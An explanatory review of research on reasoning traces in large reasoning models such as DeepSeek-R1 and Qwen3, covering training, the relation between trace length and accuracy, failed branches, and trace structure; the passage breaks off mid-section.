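# Reasoning traces in large reasoning models: length, self-reflection and the final answer

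## What a reasoning trace is and how it is studied

A large reasoning model is a language model that writes out its thinking, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The text after the trace is the final response, which contains the answer that a grader scores. Older language models could also work step by step when asked, but they mostly followed a single approach to its end, even if it was wrong. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes how reasoning models instead try several approaches, check results and abandon those that fail. OpenAI's o1 first showed in 2024 how much this could improve a model's answers, but OpenAI kept its traces hidden. DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, was the first highly capable model whose traces anyone could read, and much of the research on traces begins with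 it.

The model generates the trace and the response in the same way, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on the question and on everything the model has written so far. Markers show where the trace begins and ends. After the closing marker, the model writes the response with the whole trace still available as input, so the trace can affect the answer. In a given case it may contribute little, because the model can also reach an answer through its internal computation.

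Suppose the question is how many divisors 360 has. An invented trace, in the usual style, might run:

> 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5. To count the divisors I multiply the exponents: 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. Wait, a divisor can also leave a prime out, so I have to add one to each exponent first: 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Let me check. There are 4 choices for the power of 2, 3 for the power of 3 and 2 for the power of 5, and 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. Yes, 24.

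The final response is then "360 has 24 divisors." A candidate answer is an answer value that appears inside the trace, so the candidate answers here are 6, 24 and 24 again. The trace contains two reflections, which are passages that re-examine earlier reasoning, whether or not anything changes. The one that starts with "Wait" replaces 6 with 24, and the one that starts with "Let me check" confirms 24. Someone who counted phrases like these would find both reflections but miss that only one corrected the answer.

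### How training shapes the text

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the training recipe that most open work refers to. They used reinforcement learning to turn DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only learned to predict text, into a first reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In this process, the model attempts questions, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The score gave equal weight to an accuracy reward and a format reward. The accuracy reward checked the final answer against the known one, or ran the model's code against test cases. The format reward checked that the thinking was between the right markers. This is called outcome-reward training because no part of the score depended on whether the reasoning made sense.

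For each question the model wrote 16 outputs. The training algorithm then compared each output's reward *r* with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

*A* is the advantage. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of outputs with a negative one, within limits that keep each update small. Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs on the divisor question end in 24, and all 16 follow the format. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the four right outputs get an advantage of about +1.73 and the twelve wrong ones about −0.58. If the trace above is one of the four, the +1.73 applies to everything in it, including the false start that gave 6, the "Wait" that corrected it and the re-check that changed nothing. Over many thousands of questions, habits that raise the share of right answers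 should become more common. But habits that merely tend to accompany right answers can spread too, because the reward depends only on the answer and the format.

The recipe raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model's outputs grew steadily longer and began to include passages of reconsideration, such as a much-quoted "aha moment". Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in length solely to the model's own adaptation. This claim is slightly too strong, because they also doubled the cap on output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200 of training, and they report that both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

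R1-Zero started from a base model that had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code from the web, including pages with answers that OpenAI's models had generated.

Some of the rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1, the model that the public uses, did score the trace. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the developers added a reward for the proportion of words in the target language. A safety reward scored the whole output, including the trace, while the helpfulness reward scored only the final summary. None of these rewards checked the logic of a derivation. The developers also began R1's training with thousands of examples of a "conversational, human-aligned thinking process", as they call it. Marjanović and colleagues note that some of these examples were R1-Zero traces that human annotators had corrected. The chatty first-person voice of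 an R1 trace is therefore partly a human choice, and it is weak evidence about how the model computes.

A distilled model learns to imitate, token by token, the traces of another reasoning model, called the teacher. It learns to write "Wait" where the teacher did, whether or not the word had any effect on the teacher's reasoning. DeepSeek released several small distilled models alongside R1. R1 was also trained partly by imitation. Its developers used an intermediate model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added 200,000 other examples, and trained the original base model on all of them before a final round of reinforcement learning.

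*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models give right answers with invalid traces. Because ordinary traces are hard to check mechanically, the study used synthetic school-mathematics problems for which a program can determine which quantities each step should use. The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion) to imitate only valid traces. On problems of the length seen in training, nearly every right answer came with a valid trace. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces had correct syntax and arithmetic, and their only error was in which quantities they combined.

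They also trained models on deliberately damaged traces. Shuffling the tokens in 10% of the training sentences barely changed accuracy (60.1% on the hardest problems, against 58.0% with undamaged traces), although none of the resulting traces passed the check. Models trained on traces from unrelated problems still answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, but that figure understates the harm because most of those problems were short. On problems with fifteen operations, accuracy fell to about 20%, close to the 15% that a program would score by always answering zero.

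That 15% also affects how to read the 31.6%, since some of the right answers with invalid traces may be luck. The models are also tiny and learned by imitation, without any outcome reward, so the percentages don't carry over to R1. Puduppully and colleagues note that an invalid trace does not show that the model did no useful reasoning internally. But their result does show that we can't infer that a trace is a valid derivation of the answer just because the answer is right.

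### Rollouts, benchmarks and judges

Models usually pick each token with some randomness, so the same question can yield a different trace every time. One sampled trace with its response is called a rollout. Rollouts can differ enough to affect accuracy. When Guo and colleagues used majority voting over R1-Zero's samples for each AIME question, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7%. In a within-question comparison, researchers compare several rollouts for the same question, which holds difficulty fixed.

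Four question sets come up again and again in this research.

| Benchmark | What it contains | DeepSeek-R1's score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 problems from school mathematics competitions | 97.3% |
| AIME | The American Invitational Mathematics Examination: 15 hard problems per paper, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer | 79.8% (2024 papers) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 71.5% |
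| MMLU | About 14,000 four-option questions across 57 school, university and professional subjects | 90.8% |

The answer format affects what a study can find. A blind guess is right a quarter of the time on GPQA-Diamond or MMLU and almost never on AIME, so a model's correct answer without its trace shows much less on MMLU than on AIME.

A program can score the final answers, but it cannot easily decide whether a passage is a correction or a mere confirmation. Traces run to thousands of tokens and studies use thousands of traces, so researchers mostly hand the labelling to another language model, an "LLM judge", with written instructions. The labels are then only as good as the judge. The usual test is to have people label a sample as well and compute Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

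$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if both labelled at random with their own usual frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be much lower than the raw rate of agreement. For example, if a judge and a human each label 90% of reflections as confirming and 10% as correcting, chance alone would give 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so if they agree on 90% of reflections, kappa is only 0.44. Corrections may well be the rare category in real traces, so a high percentage of agreement is weak evidence that a judge's labels are reliable.

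### Correlations, interventions and internal readings

In the simplest studies, researchers collect many rollouts, measure a feature of the text, such as its length or how often "wait" occurs, and test whether it correlates with correct answers. This is easy to do and shows what traces normally look like, but it cannot establish causation. Hard questions produce both long traces and errors, so long traces will correlate with errors even if length does no harm. Comparing rollouts of the same question removes this problem but not others. For example, a rollout that happens to start badly may end up both long and wrong because of the bad start.

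In an intervention, a researcher changes the trace and observes how the model continues. The researcher can delete the sentence with the 6 from the divisor trace, cut the trace short and make the model answer (forced answering), or regenerate everything from the "Wait" onwards many times (resampling). If the outcome changes, the altered text made a difference, which correlation alone cannot establish. However, the edited trace may be one the model would never have written, so the model's behaviour on it may be a poor guide to its behaviour on its own traces.

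Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell by reading a trace which earlier sentence influenced a later one. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 15 easy word problems. They removed one sentence at a time, had the model rewrite a later "target" sentence with all randomness switched off, and asked an LLM judge whether the meaning had changed. They checked 200 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found no errors, but did not report a kappa. Then 80 people with university degrees saw the target sentence and four earlier ones, and had to pick the one whose removal had changed it. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about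 40% of the time.

This is a good reason not to read a trace as an explanation of itself, though one of the test's examples suggests a milder reading. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and the sentence that stated the 60 metres was a wrong choice. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model wrote a different transition at that point, but it still had the fact, which was in the question. So the readers were mostly failing to predict what the model would write next, which is different from failing to see what its answer is based on.

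Internal readings use a model's activations instead of its text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes as the model writes. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read information from them, such as the answer the model is about to give. If a probe finds 24 in the activations before the trace mentions it, the information was already there, but the probe may have picked up a pattern that plays no part in producing the answer. To find out whether the model was using the information, the researcher has to change the activations and check whether the answer changes.

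### Who can read the traces

Researchers need the raw trace to intervene on its text, and to use probes they also need the model's weights. Most of this work is therefore limited to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss show their traces in full, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* says the company's hosted models do not offer this "for the time being".

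As of late 2026, the large closed providers still withhold raw traces. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but newer Claude models provide it only on request. Requests that try to elicit the reasoning in the response may be refused. OpenAI also withholds the raw tokens and offers summaries on request, and it describes some of its limits on reusing reasoning between requests as safeguards against distillation. Google documents "thought summaries" for its Gemini 2.5 and 3 series.

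Gemini used to display its raw thoughts. When Google replaced them with summaries, developers who had relied on them for debugging objected. A Google product manager quoted in VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* called the change "purely cosmetic". Anthropic switched to summaries with the Claude 4 models, according to *Extended thinking*, an older version of its documentation.

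Summaries leave out details that matter for research. A fair summary of the divisor trace might be "factorised 360 and counted 24 divisors", which omits the 6, the "Wait" and the re-check. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens a model used, so outsiders can study the length of its closed models' traces, but little else about them. The findings about reflection and correction therefore come mostly from R1, Qwen3 and their distilled versions. Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasons much as R1 does, while gpt-oss follows a very different pattern, which suggests that these findings may not hold for all models.

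## Trace length and correctness

Researchers can study whether longer thinking helps by making any of four comparisons. They can check whether a model does better on questions where it writes more, or compare longer and shorter rollouts of the same question. They can also compare models that write a lot with models that write little, or deliberately change the length of a model's traces and measure the effect on its accuracy. These comparisons can give opposite results for the same model, mainly because some questions are harder than others.

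Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question 100 times each. It is right 90% of the time on the easy one and 30% on the hard one, whatever the length of the trace. But it writes long traces more often on the hard one.

| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 72 of 80 correct (90%) | 18 of 20 correct (90%) |
| Hard question | 6 of 20 correct (30%) | 24 of 80 correct (30%) |
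| Both together | 78 of 100 correct (78%) | 42 of 100 correct (42%) |

Within either question, trace length makes no difference to correctness. In the pooled data, short traces are correct far more often than long ones, and the correlation between length and correctness is −0.37, but this gap is due entirely to difficulty, which is a confounder. Shortening this model's traces because of the bottom row would therefore not improve its accuracy.

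### How length relates to difficulty

Large open models tend to write longer traces for harder questions. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's traces on MATH-500 averaged 299 words for prealgebra and 1,608 for counting and probability. On code, *SEER* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B averaged about 3,600 thinking tokens on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and about 9,200 on the harder LiveCodeBench.

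However, trace length is a poor measure of difficulty. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) studied a case where they could measure difficulty exactly. They trained a small model (about 380 million parameters) from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each paired with a log of how the search algorithm A* solved it. A* finds a shortest path by repeatedly expanding the cell with the lowest sum of the distance travelled so far and the estimated distance remaining. The log has one entry for every cell that A* creates or expands, so its length measures how much work A* did to solve the maze. For a new maze, the model wrote its own log and then a path.

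On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a valid path 80% of the time, and the length of its traces roughly followed the length of A*'s. On mazes from a generator with a different structure, the two lengths were no longer related. On 100 grids with no walls, the easiest case, the model found a valid path only 5 times, and on some grids it kept writing up to the limit of 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it needs.

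But this model was trained only to imitate logs, with no reward for right answers, and it mostly failed on the empty grids. The length of its failed outputs is weak evidence about successful traces. For larger models, the study gives reason to suspect that a long trace sometimes means the question is unfamiliar rather than hard.

Training may also make traces longer than necessary on every question. Outcome rewards usually ignore length, and Zhai and colleagues offer a proof that under such a reward no policy with a finite expected length is optimal. In their model, a problem needs *K* successful steps. At each point the reasoner can attempt a step, which succeeds with probability *p*, write filler, or stop. It earns 1 if at least *K* steps succeeded before it stopped, and 0 otherwise. The proof considers any policy that sometimes stops too early. If the policy instead kept attempting steps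 until *K* had succeeded, it would be certain to succeed.

The improved policy, however, also has a finite expected length. A reasoner that attempts steps until *K* have succeeded and then stops needs *K*/*p* attempts on average (six, if *K* is 3 and *p* is one half), and it always earns the reward. So the theorem fails for a reasoner that can detect when it has solved the problem. It would hold for a reasoner without that ability, because one more attempt would always slightly raise its chance of success. A reward that ignores length removes the incentive to be brief, but it doesn't by itself make endless thinking optimal.

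### Comparing traces across questions

Zhai and colleagues also looked at how accuracy changes with trace length. They collected three traces for each of 150 MATH-500 problems from each of four models, including QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model from Alibaba. They then sorted each model's 450 traces by length and divided them into deciles.

| Model | Accuracy, shortest decile | Highest accuracy | Accuracy, ninth decile | Accuracy, longest decile | Mean length, longest decile |
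|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0% | 93.3% (third and fourth) | 62.2% | 44.4% | 4,525 words |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.4% | 91.1% (third) | 51.1% | 24.4% | 4,727 words |
| QwQ-32B | 84.4% | 93.3% (fourth) | 66.7% | 73.3% | 7,074 words |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.3% | 100% (second) | 68.9% | 84.4% | 8,898 words |

They describe the curves for R1 and its distilled version as an inverted U and the curve for Qwen3 as essentially flat. They explain the difference by saying that an unusually long trace is a sign of struggle in the first two models and a matter of style in Qwen3 and QwQ. The numbers only partly support this. Qwen3's curve is not flat, since its accuracy dropped by 31 points between the second and ninth deciles before it recovered. Each decile holds only 45 traces, so the rise in R1's accuracy from 80.0% to 93.3% amounts to six more correct traces, although the fall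 to 44.4% is too large to be noise.

That fall may still have little to do with length, because each decile combines traces from different problems. The traces in R1's longest decile are on average 32 times as long as those in its shortest. Traces for the same problem vary much less in length. When R1 solved a problem three times out of three, the shortest trace was on average only 16.3% shorter than one picked at random. Most of the variation in length therefore seems to come from differences between problems, and the longest decile probably contains mostly hard ones. Zhai and colleagues also drew separate curves for each of the benchmark's five difficulty levels. This narrows the range of difficulty within a curve, but each level still includes many different problems.

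The token limit also distorts the comparison. A model that reaches the limit usually hasn't written a final response, so a grader counts the rollout as wrong, and the rollout is necessarily among the longest. This links length with failure even if the model would have answered correctly with more tokens. Huang and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation reached a 16,384-token limit on 52.7% of LiveCodeBench problems.

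However, a higher limit would not have helped most of these runs. Huang and colleagues examined 3,298 truncated outputs across all their models and benchmarks and found that 86.4% were loops, defined as the same 30-token sequence occurring at least 20 times. These looping traces were long because the model had already failed and was repeating itself.

Truncation may also explain why the models in the decile study differ. Zhai and colleagues give a limit of 8,192 tokens for all four models, but Qwen3's longest traces average 8,898 words, too many to fit, so the limit apparently didn't apply to Qwen3. It may well have cut off R1's traces, because mathematical text uses many tokens per word, and at 1.8 tokens per word a trace of 4,525 words is roughly at the limit. The two models whose accuracy collapses in the longest decile are the two whose longest traces come close to the limit by this estimate,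 so their traces may have been cut off while those of QwQ and Qwen3 were not.

### Comparing rollouts of the same question

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough comparison of traces that answer the same question. It tested ten models: DeepSeek-R1, two of its distilled versions, three sizes of Qwen3, two sizes of gpt-oss, and two closed models whose traces outsiders could read at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini. Each model answered each question 16 times. The questions were 300 US mathematics competition problems from HARP, which has six difficulty levels, and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

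To remove the effect of difficulty, they subtracted the question's own average from each measurement. If *x* is the length of trace *i* on question *q*, and *y* is 1 when its answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the adjusted values are

$$\tilde{x}_{qi} = x_{qi} - \bar{x}_q, \qquad \tilde{y}_{qi} = y_{qi} - \bar{y}_q$$

They then computed the correlation between the adjusted values over all traces. In the example with the easy and the hard question, this correlation is exactly zero, as it should be. Questions that a model always or never got right drop out, because they can't show whether length matters.

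Besides length, the researchers measured how much of each trace reviewed earlier material. They split the traces into chunks at phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me check", and had an LLM judge, Llama 4 Maverick, label each chunk as progress or review. A progress chunk produces something that later steps use, while a review chunk rereads, checks, restates or withdraws earlier material. The review ratio is the share of the trace's characters that are in review chunks. The researchers also labelled 30 long traces by hand, and their published agreement table implies a kappa of about 0.77 between the judge's labels and theirs, which is fairly good. By the hand labels, 64% of the text in those traces was review.

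Most models were less often right when their traces were longer, in both mathematics and science. A higher review ratio also went with lower accuracy for most models. The one clear exception was Claude 3.7, which did better on mathematics when it reviewed more. The results were most consistent on the three hardest levels of HARP. On easier questions they were mixed, and some DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces and more review.

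So question difficulty alone doesn't explain the link between length and errors, but the link may be weak. Feng and colleagues emphasise the direction and statistical significance of the correlations, but with 100 usable questions and 16 traces each, a correlation as small as 0.05 would pass the usual significance test. For most models they also pooled traces sampled at four levels of randomness, so some of the variation within a question may come from that setting.

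Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on several AIME 2024 problems rose with trace length, reached a peak and then fell. They ran the model 50 times on each of the 30 problems and sorted each problem's traces into five groups by length. The average over all 30 problems had the same shape once they rescaled each problem's lengths to run from 0 to 1. They call the best range of lengths for a problem its "sweet spot". R1 also showed this pattern when it multiplied numbers of 7 to 11 digits. It was always right on numbers of up to 6 digits and nearly always wrong on numbers of more than 12, whatever the length of the trace.

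The sweet spot is compatible with a negative correlation between trace length and correctness. Correlation measures a straight-line trend, so it comes out negative if most traces are longer than the length where accuracy peaks. But a problem's sweet spot can be found only by sampling and grading dozens of rollouts, and this experiment doesn't show that steering R1's traces into that range would improve its performance.

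Marjanović and colleagues suggest two reasons why accuracy falls among the longest traces. R1 may start with a wrong approach and continue without finding the right answer until it stops, or it may find the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one. In the first case, the error comes before the extra reasoning, so stopping the model sooner would only produce a wrong answer faster. In the second, the extra reasoning causes the error.

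Loops can also make failed traces longer than successful ones within a single question. Huang and colleagues generated 10,000 solutions to one HumanEval problem with each of three distilled R1 models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the median failed trace had 9,489 tokens and the median successful one 8,296. The relative gap looks much larger on a second, easier problem, where failed traces averaged 2,037 tokens and successful ones 850. But a small share of very long traces can raise an average substantially. If 8% of the failed runs had looped until they hit the 16,384-token limit, and the rest had averaged the same length as the successful ones, the average for failures would be about 2,090.

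### Failed branches

Feng and colleagues suspected that length and review were only stand-ins for something more specific, the time that a model spends on approaches it later abandons. To measure this, they turned each trace into a graph. They gave the trace to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its own thinking switched off, and asked for a description in Graphviz, a standard text format for diagrams. Each distinct step becomes a node, and an arrow runs from one step to another if the second uses information from the first. A new attempt branches off from the step where it really starts, not from the dead end before it. Claude also colours each node as successful or failed. The failed-step fraction is then

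$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed nodes}}{\text{number of all nodes}}$$

The divisor trace from the previous section might give six nodes: the problem, the factorisation, the wrong count of 6, the corrected count of 24, the re-check and the final answer. Only the wrong count is a failed node, so the failed-step fraction is 1/6. A step counts as failed if the trace abandons it, whether or not the step is mistaken. A trace that reaches a wrong answer without abandoning any step therefore has a failed-step fraction of zero.

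Even so, the fraction predicted correctness better than length or review ratio did. Among traces for the same question, a lower fraction went with higher accuracy for all ten models in both mathematics and science, including Claude 3.7, which was the exception for review ratio. The timing of the first failure made little or no difference.

The researchers then tried to show that failed steps cause errors. In their first test, they sampled 64 answers to each question and kept the one whose trace had the lowest failed-step fraction. This raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over a random choice, and it also improved every model on GPQA-Diamond. Picking the shortest trace or the one with the least review usually helped less. Selecting among finished answers doesn't change how the model reached them, so any measure that correlates with correctness would raise accuracy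 in this test. The result is therefore not causal evidence, although Feng and colleagues call it that.

In the same test, picking the shortest trace reduced the accuracy of Qwen models to zero on a separate set of HARP problems. The researchers suspect that these problems were in Qwen's training data, but it is hard to see why that would make the shortest traces wrong, since a memorised answer should be both short and right. Perhaps the shortest of 64 outputs was defective.

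Their second test is an intervention. They took 80 traces by R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120B that had ended in wrong answers, and located a failed branch in each. In one version they deleted everything after the branch, in another they removed the branch as well, and in a third they replaced the branch with a short summary. The model then continued each version eight times. They did this for both the first and the last failed branch of each trace.

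| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B, first branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, last branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the failed branch raised the chance of a right answer by 8 to 14 percentage points, so a failed attempt can still reduce accuracy after the model has abandoned it. For R1, replacing the branch with a summary worked almost as well as removing it, which suggests that the long text of the attempt caused the harm, rather than the information that it had failed. For gpt-oss, however, summarizing the first branch instead of removing it eliminated most of the gain.

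These figures probably overstate the harm that failed branches do in general. Every trace in the experiment had ended in a wrong answer, so the sample favours branches that misled the model. In traces that reached a correct answer, a failed branch may have been harmless or even useful, because it ruled something out. The researchers also ran no control in which they removed an equally long stretch that had not failed.

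### Holding the plan fixed as well

Two traces for the same question can differ in approach as well as length. A trace that works through many cases will be longer than one that takes a shortcut, and will have more chances to go wrong. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, therefore compared only traces that follow the same plan. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same questions and paired traces that took the same approach, with one at least 1.5 times as long as the other. An LLM judge decided whether the plans matched, with all numbers masked.

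When the plan was not held fixed, longer traces were less likely to be correct. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, the correlation between length and correctness was −0.252. With the plan fixed, Wang and Reid measured the difference in accuracy between the longer and the shorter trace, which is not on the same scale as a correlation. On MATH-500, this difference was −0.5 percentage points across 13 reasoning models (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 0.0), which is too small to matter in practice.

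The distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 were an exception, as their longer traces were more accurate by 1.9 points. Other models trained on similar data from the same teacher showed no such effect, so Wang and Reid regard it as a peculiarity of those distilled versions. They also had labellers examine the extra text in the longer traces without knowing which trace was right. Checking, unlike elaboration or restatement, distinguished the pairs in which the longer trace was right from those in which the shorter one was.

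These results depend heavily on the judge. In a related task, it agreed with a stronger model 88.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.59. Wang and Reid therefore had a second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, repeat the work on 6,065 pairs. The advantage stayed near zero for the reasoning models and grew to 3.2 points for the R1 distillations.

This is consistent with the finding that longer rollouts of the same question are less often right. A trace that runs into trouble and changes its approach may no longer share a plan with any shorter trace, so pairing traces by plan tends to leave out the failed attempts that Feng and colleagues found harmful. Together, the two studies suggest that using more words for the same reasoning is harmless, and that long traces do worse because they more often contain failed attempts.

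### Comparing models

Comparisons between models are even less informative about the effect of length, because they can't separate it from the effects of size, training data and style. Feng and colleagues plotted each model's average length and review ratio against its accuracy and found no pattern that held across models. On HumanEval, Huang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b solved 92.7% of the problems with an average of 481 thinking tokens, while a 32-billion-parameter distillation of R1 solved 88.4% with an average of 3,136. Qwen3.5-397B solved 95.7% with an average of 6,052 tokens, while the smaller Qwen3.5-122B solved slightly more with 2,561.

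### Changing the length on purpose

Huang and colleagues removed the trace entirely by giving the model an empty thinking section, and compared six models with and without thinking on three coding benchmarks. Thinking raised accuracy by an average of 6.6 percentage points. Qwen3-8B gained 21 points on LiveCodeBench, but Qwen3.5-397B lost 0.6 points on HumanEval, where it already solved 96.3% of the problems without thinking. Written reasoning may help more than these figures suggest, because models can still reason in the response when thinking is off. On LiveCodeBench, some models' responses averaged more than 2,000 tokens without thinking.

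Asking for brevity has smaller and less predictable effects. When Huang and colleagues told seven models to reason as concisely as possible, traces shortened by 0.2% to 50.5%. On HumanEval, no model lost accuracy. On MBPP, another set of Python exercises, three models improved and four got worse, including the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, which lost 5.6 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a 1.8-point change there is three problems. Some of the gains may have come from fewer runs hitting the token limit.

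Researchers can also impose a budget, cutting off the trace at a set number of tokens and forcing an answer. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, R1 wrote an average of 1,388 tokens without a budget, and Marjanović and colleagues could cut nearly half of its output with little loss of accuracy. This result is for easy problems, where there is more to cut.

Training can shorten traces more reliably than instructions. Huang and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation solve each training problem three times, kept the shortest correct solution, discarded those that were still unusually long, and trained the model on the rest. Its traces became 34.6% shorter on average over four tasks, and its accuracy rose on all of them. On three of the tasks, though, most of the rise came from the extra training itself. On a set of mathematical programming problems, accuracy rose from 63.7%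 to 74.9%, but training on the model's own solutions without selecting for brevity gave 74.6%. Shortening the traces therefore did not reduce accuracy here, but the results don't establish that it improved the model.

The effect on accuracy depends heavily on how the traces are shortened. Another method, TokenSkip, trains a model on traces from which a program has deleted the less important tokens. In the same comparison, its stronger setting cut the traces on those mathematical problems by 17.9%, about half as much as the first method did, and accuracy fell to 1.6%. The first method kept whole solutions that the model had written itself, while TokenSkip trained the model on fragments.

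Lengthening reasoning traces has had mixed results. The usual technique is to insert "Wait" when the model is about to stop. According to Wang and Reid, *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (Ghosal and colleagues, 2025) found that additional thinking helps at first but eventually lowers accuracy.

Wang and Reid instead lengthened traces by rewriting them. They produced a concise and a wordy version of the same reasoning, masked the numbers, and had a model complete the answer from each. The wordy version usually led to slightly higher accuracy, typically by 1 to 4 points when an LLM judge checked that the two versions were equivalent. The effect was positive in 25 of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the count includes every combination that was positive under at least one of two checking methods. About 21 would have qualified if the signs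 had been independent coin flips.

A further experiment padded a concise trace with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Six models did about as well with the padded trace as with the concise one. They scored 2 to 25 points higher with a wordier version of the actual reasoning than with the padded trace, though the wordier version was only slightly longer. Extra tokens alone therefore gave these models little or no benefit. However, the traces were only about 120 to 140 words long and the models had not written them, so the result may not extend to the thousands of tokens that a reasoning model writes for itself.

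## How traces explore a problem

Two traces of the same length can explore a problem very differently. One may try several methods, while the other repeatedly goes over a single method. To describe such differences, researchers divide traces into parts and classify each part by what it does.

### The stages of a trace

Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's traces usually go through four stages. One of their examples is a question about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre.

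1. In the problem definition, R1 restates the question and identifies what it needs to find, which here is the total number of bolts.
2. In the bloom cycle, it breaks the problem into parts and reaches a first candidate answer. Half of 2 is 1, so the total is 3.
3. In the reconstruction cycles, it reconsiders something from the bloom cycle. R1 re-examines the phrase "half that much" three times and gets 3 each time.
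4. In the final decision, it writes that it is confident and gives 3 as the answer.

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label these stages in 400 traces, and they inspected its labels themselves. The traces included 100 from each of four tasks: mathematics, questions with misleading context, grammatically confusing sentences and harmful requests. The problem definition stayed about the same length across tasks, as did the final decision, and most of the difference in total length came from the reconstruction cycles. The bloom cycle was usually the longest, and later cycles tended to be shorter, with an occasional long one.

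In a long reconstruction cycle, R1 typically breaks the problem down in a new way and follows that approach through to an answer, which Marjanović and colleagues call a rebloom. In a short cycle, R1 either returns to an idea it has already examined, which they call rumination, or drops a new idea without following it through, which they call abandonment.

All of these occur in R1's trace for a problem from MATH-500, which asks how many ways 8 people can sit around a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together. In the bloom cycle, R1 treats the three as a block and gets the correct answer, 720. It then tries fixing Pierre's seat and gets 240, because it counts only the arrangements with Pierre between Rosa and Thomas. In cycle 13, it repeats much the same calculation and gets 240 again. In cycle 18, it starts on a formula and drops it, and in cycle 20, another new approach gives 480.

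Marjanović and colleagues measured rumination with two statistics. The first is the proportion of five-word sequences in the trace that are repeats. The second measures the variety of its words:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{w} p(w)\log_2 p(w)}{\log_2 N}$$

*N* is the number of words in the trace, and *p*(*w*) is the fraction of those words that are *w*. The result is 1 if no word occurs twice, and it falls as the trace reuses words. For example, "let me check, let me check" has six words, and its three different words each make up a third of the total, so it scores log₂3 / log₂6, or 0.61.

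On harder mathematics problems, R1's traces contained more repeated sequences and less variety. But longer texts generally repeat more, and dividing by log₂*N* doesn't fully correct for this, because new words become rarer as a text goes on. Harder problems also get longer traces, so length may explain part of the trend. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the rate of rumination did not follow trace length across the four tasks. Both statistics are also indirect, since they miss an old idea restated in new words and count a formula that the model repeats for good reason.

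### From sentences to transition rates

A more general method turns the trace into a sequence of roles. In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) gave each sentence of a trace one of six roles: planning, assignment, verification, backtracking (rejecting or revising an earlier step), finalization (moving to the reported answer) and "other". They included assignment, which covers sentences that set a variable to true or false, because their traces were about logic problems.

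The same method works for the divisor trace from the first section if "calculation" replaces "assignment". The first two sentences are calculation, the one that starts with "Wait" is backtracking, the next two are verification, and "Yes, 24" is finalization. The transition rate from role *i* to role *j* is the number of times that *j* directly follows *i*, divided by the number of times that anything follows *i*:

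$$P_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}$$

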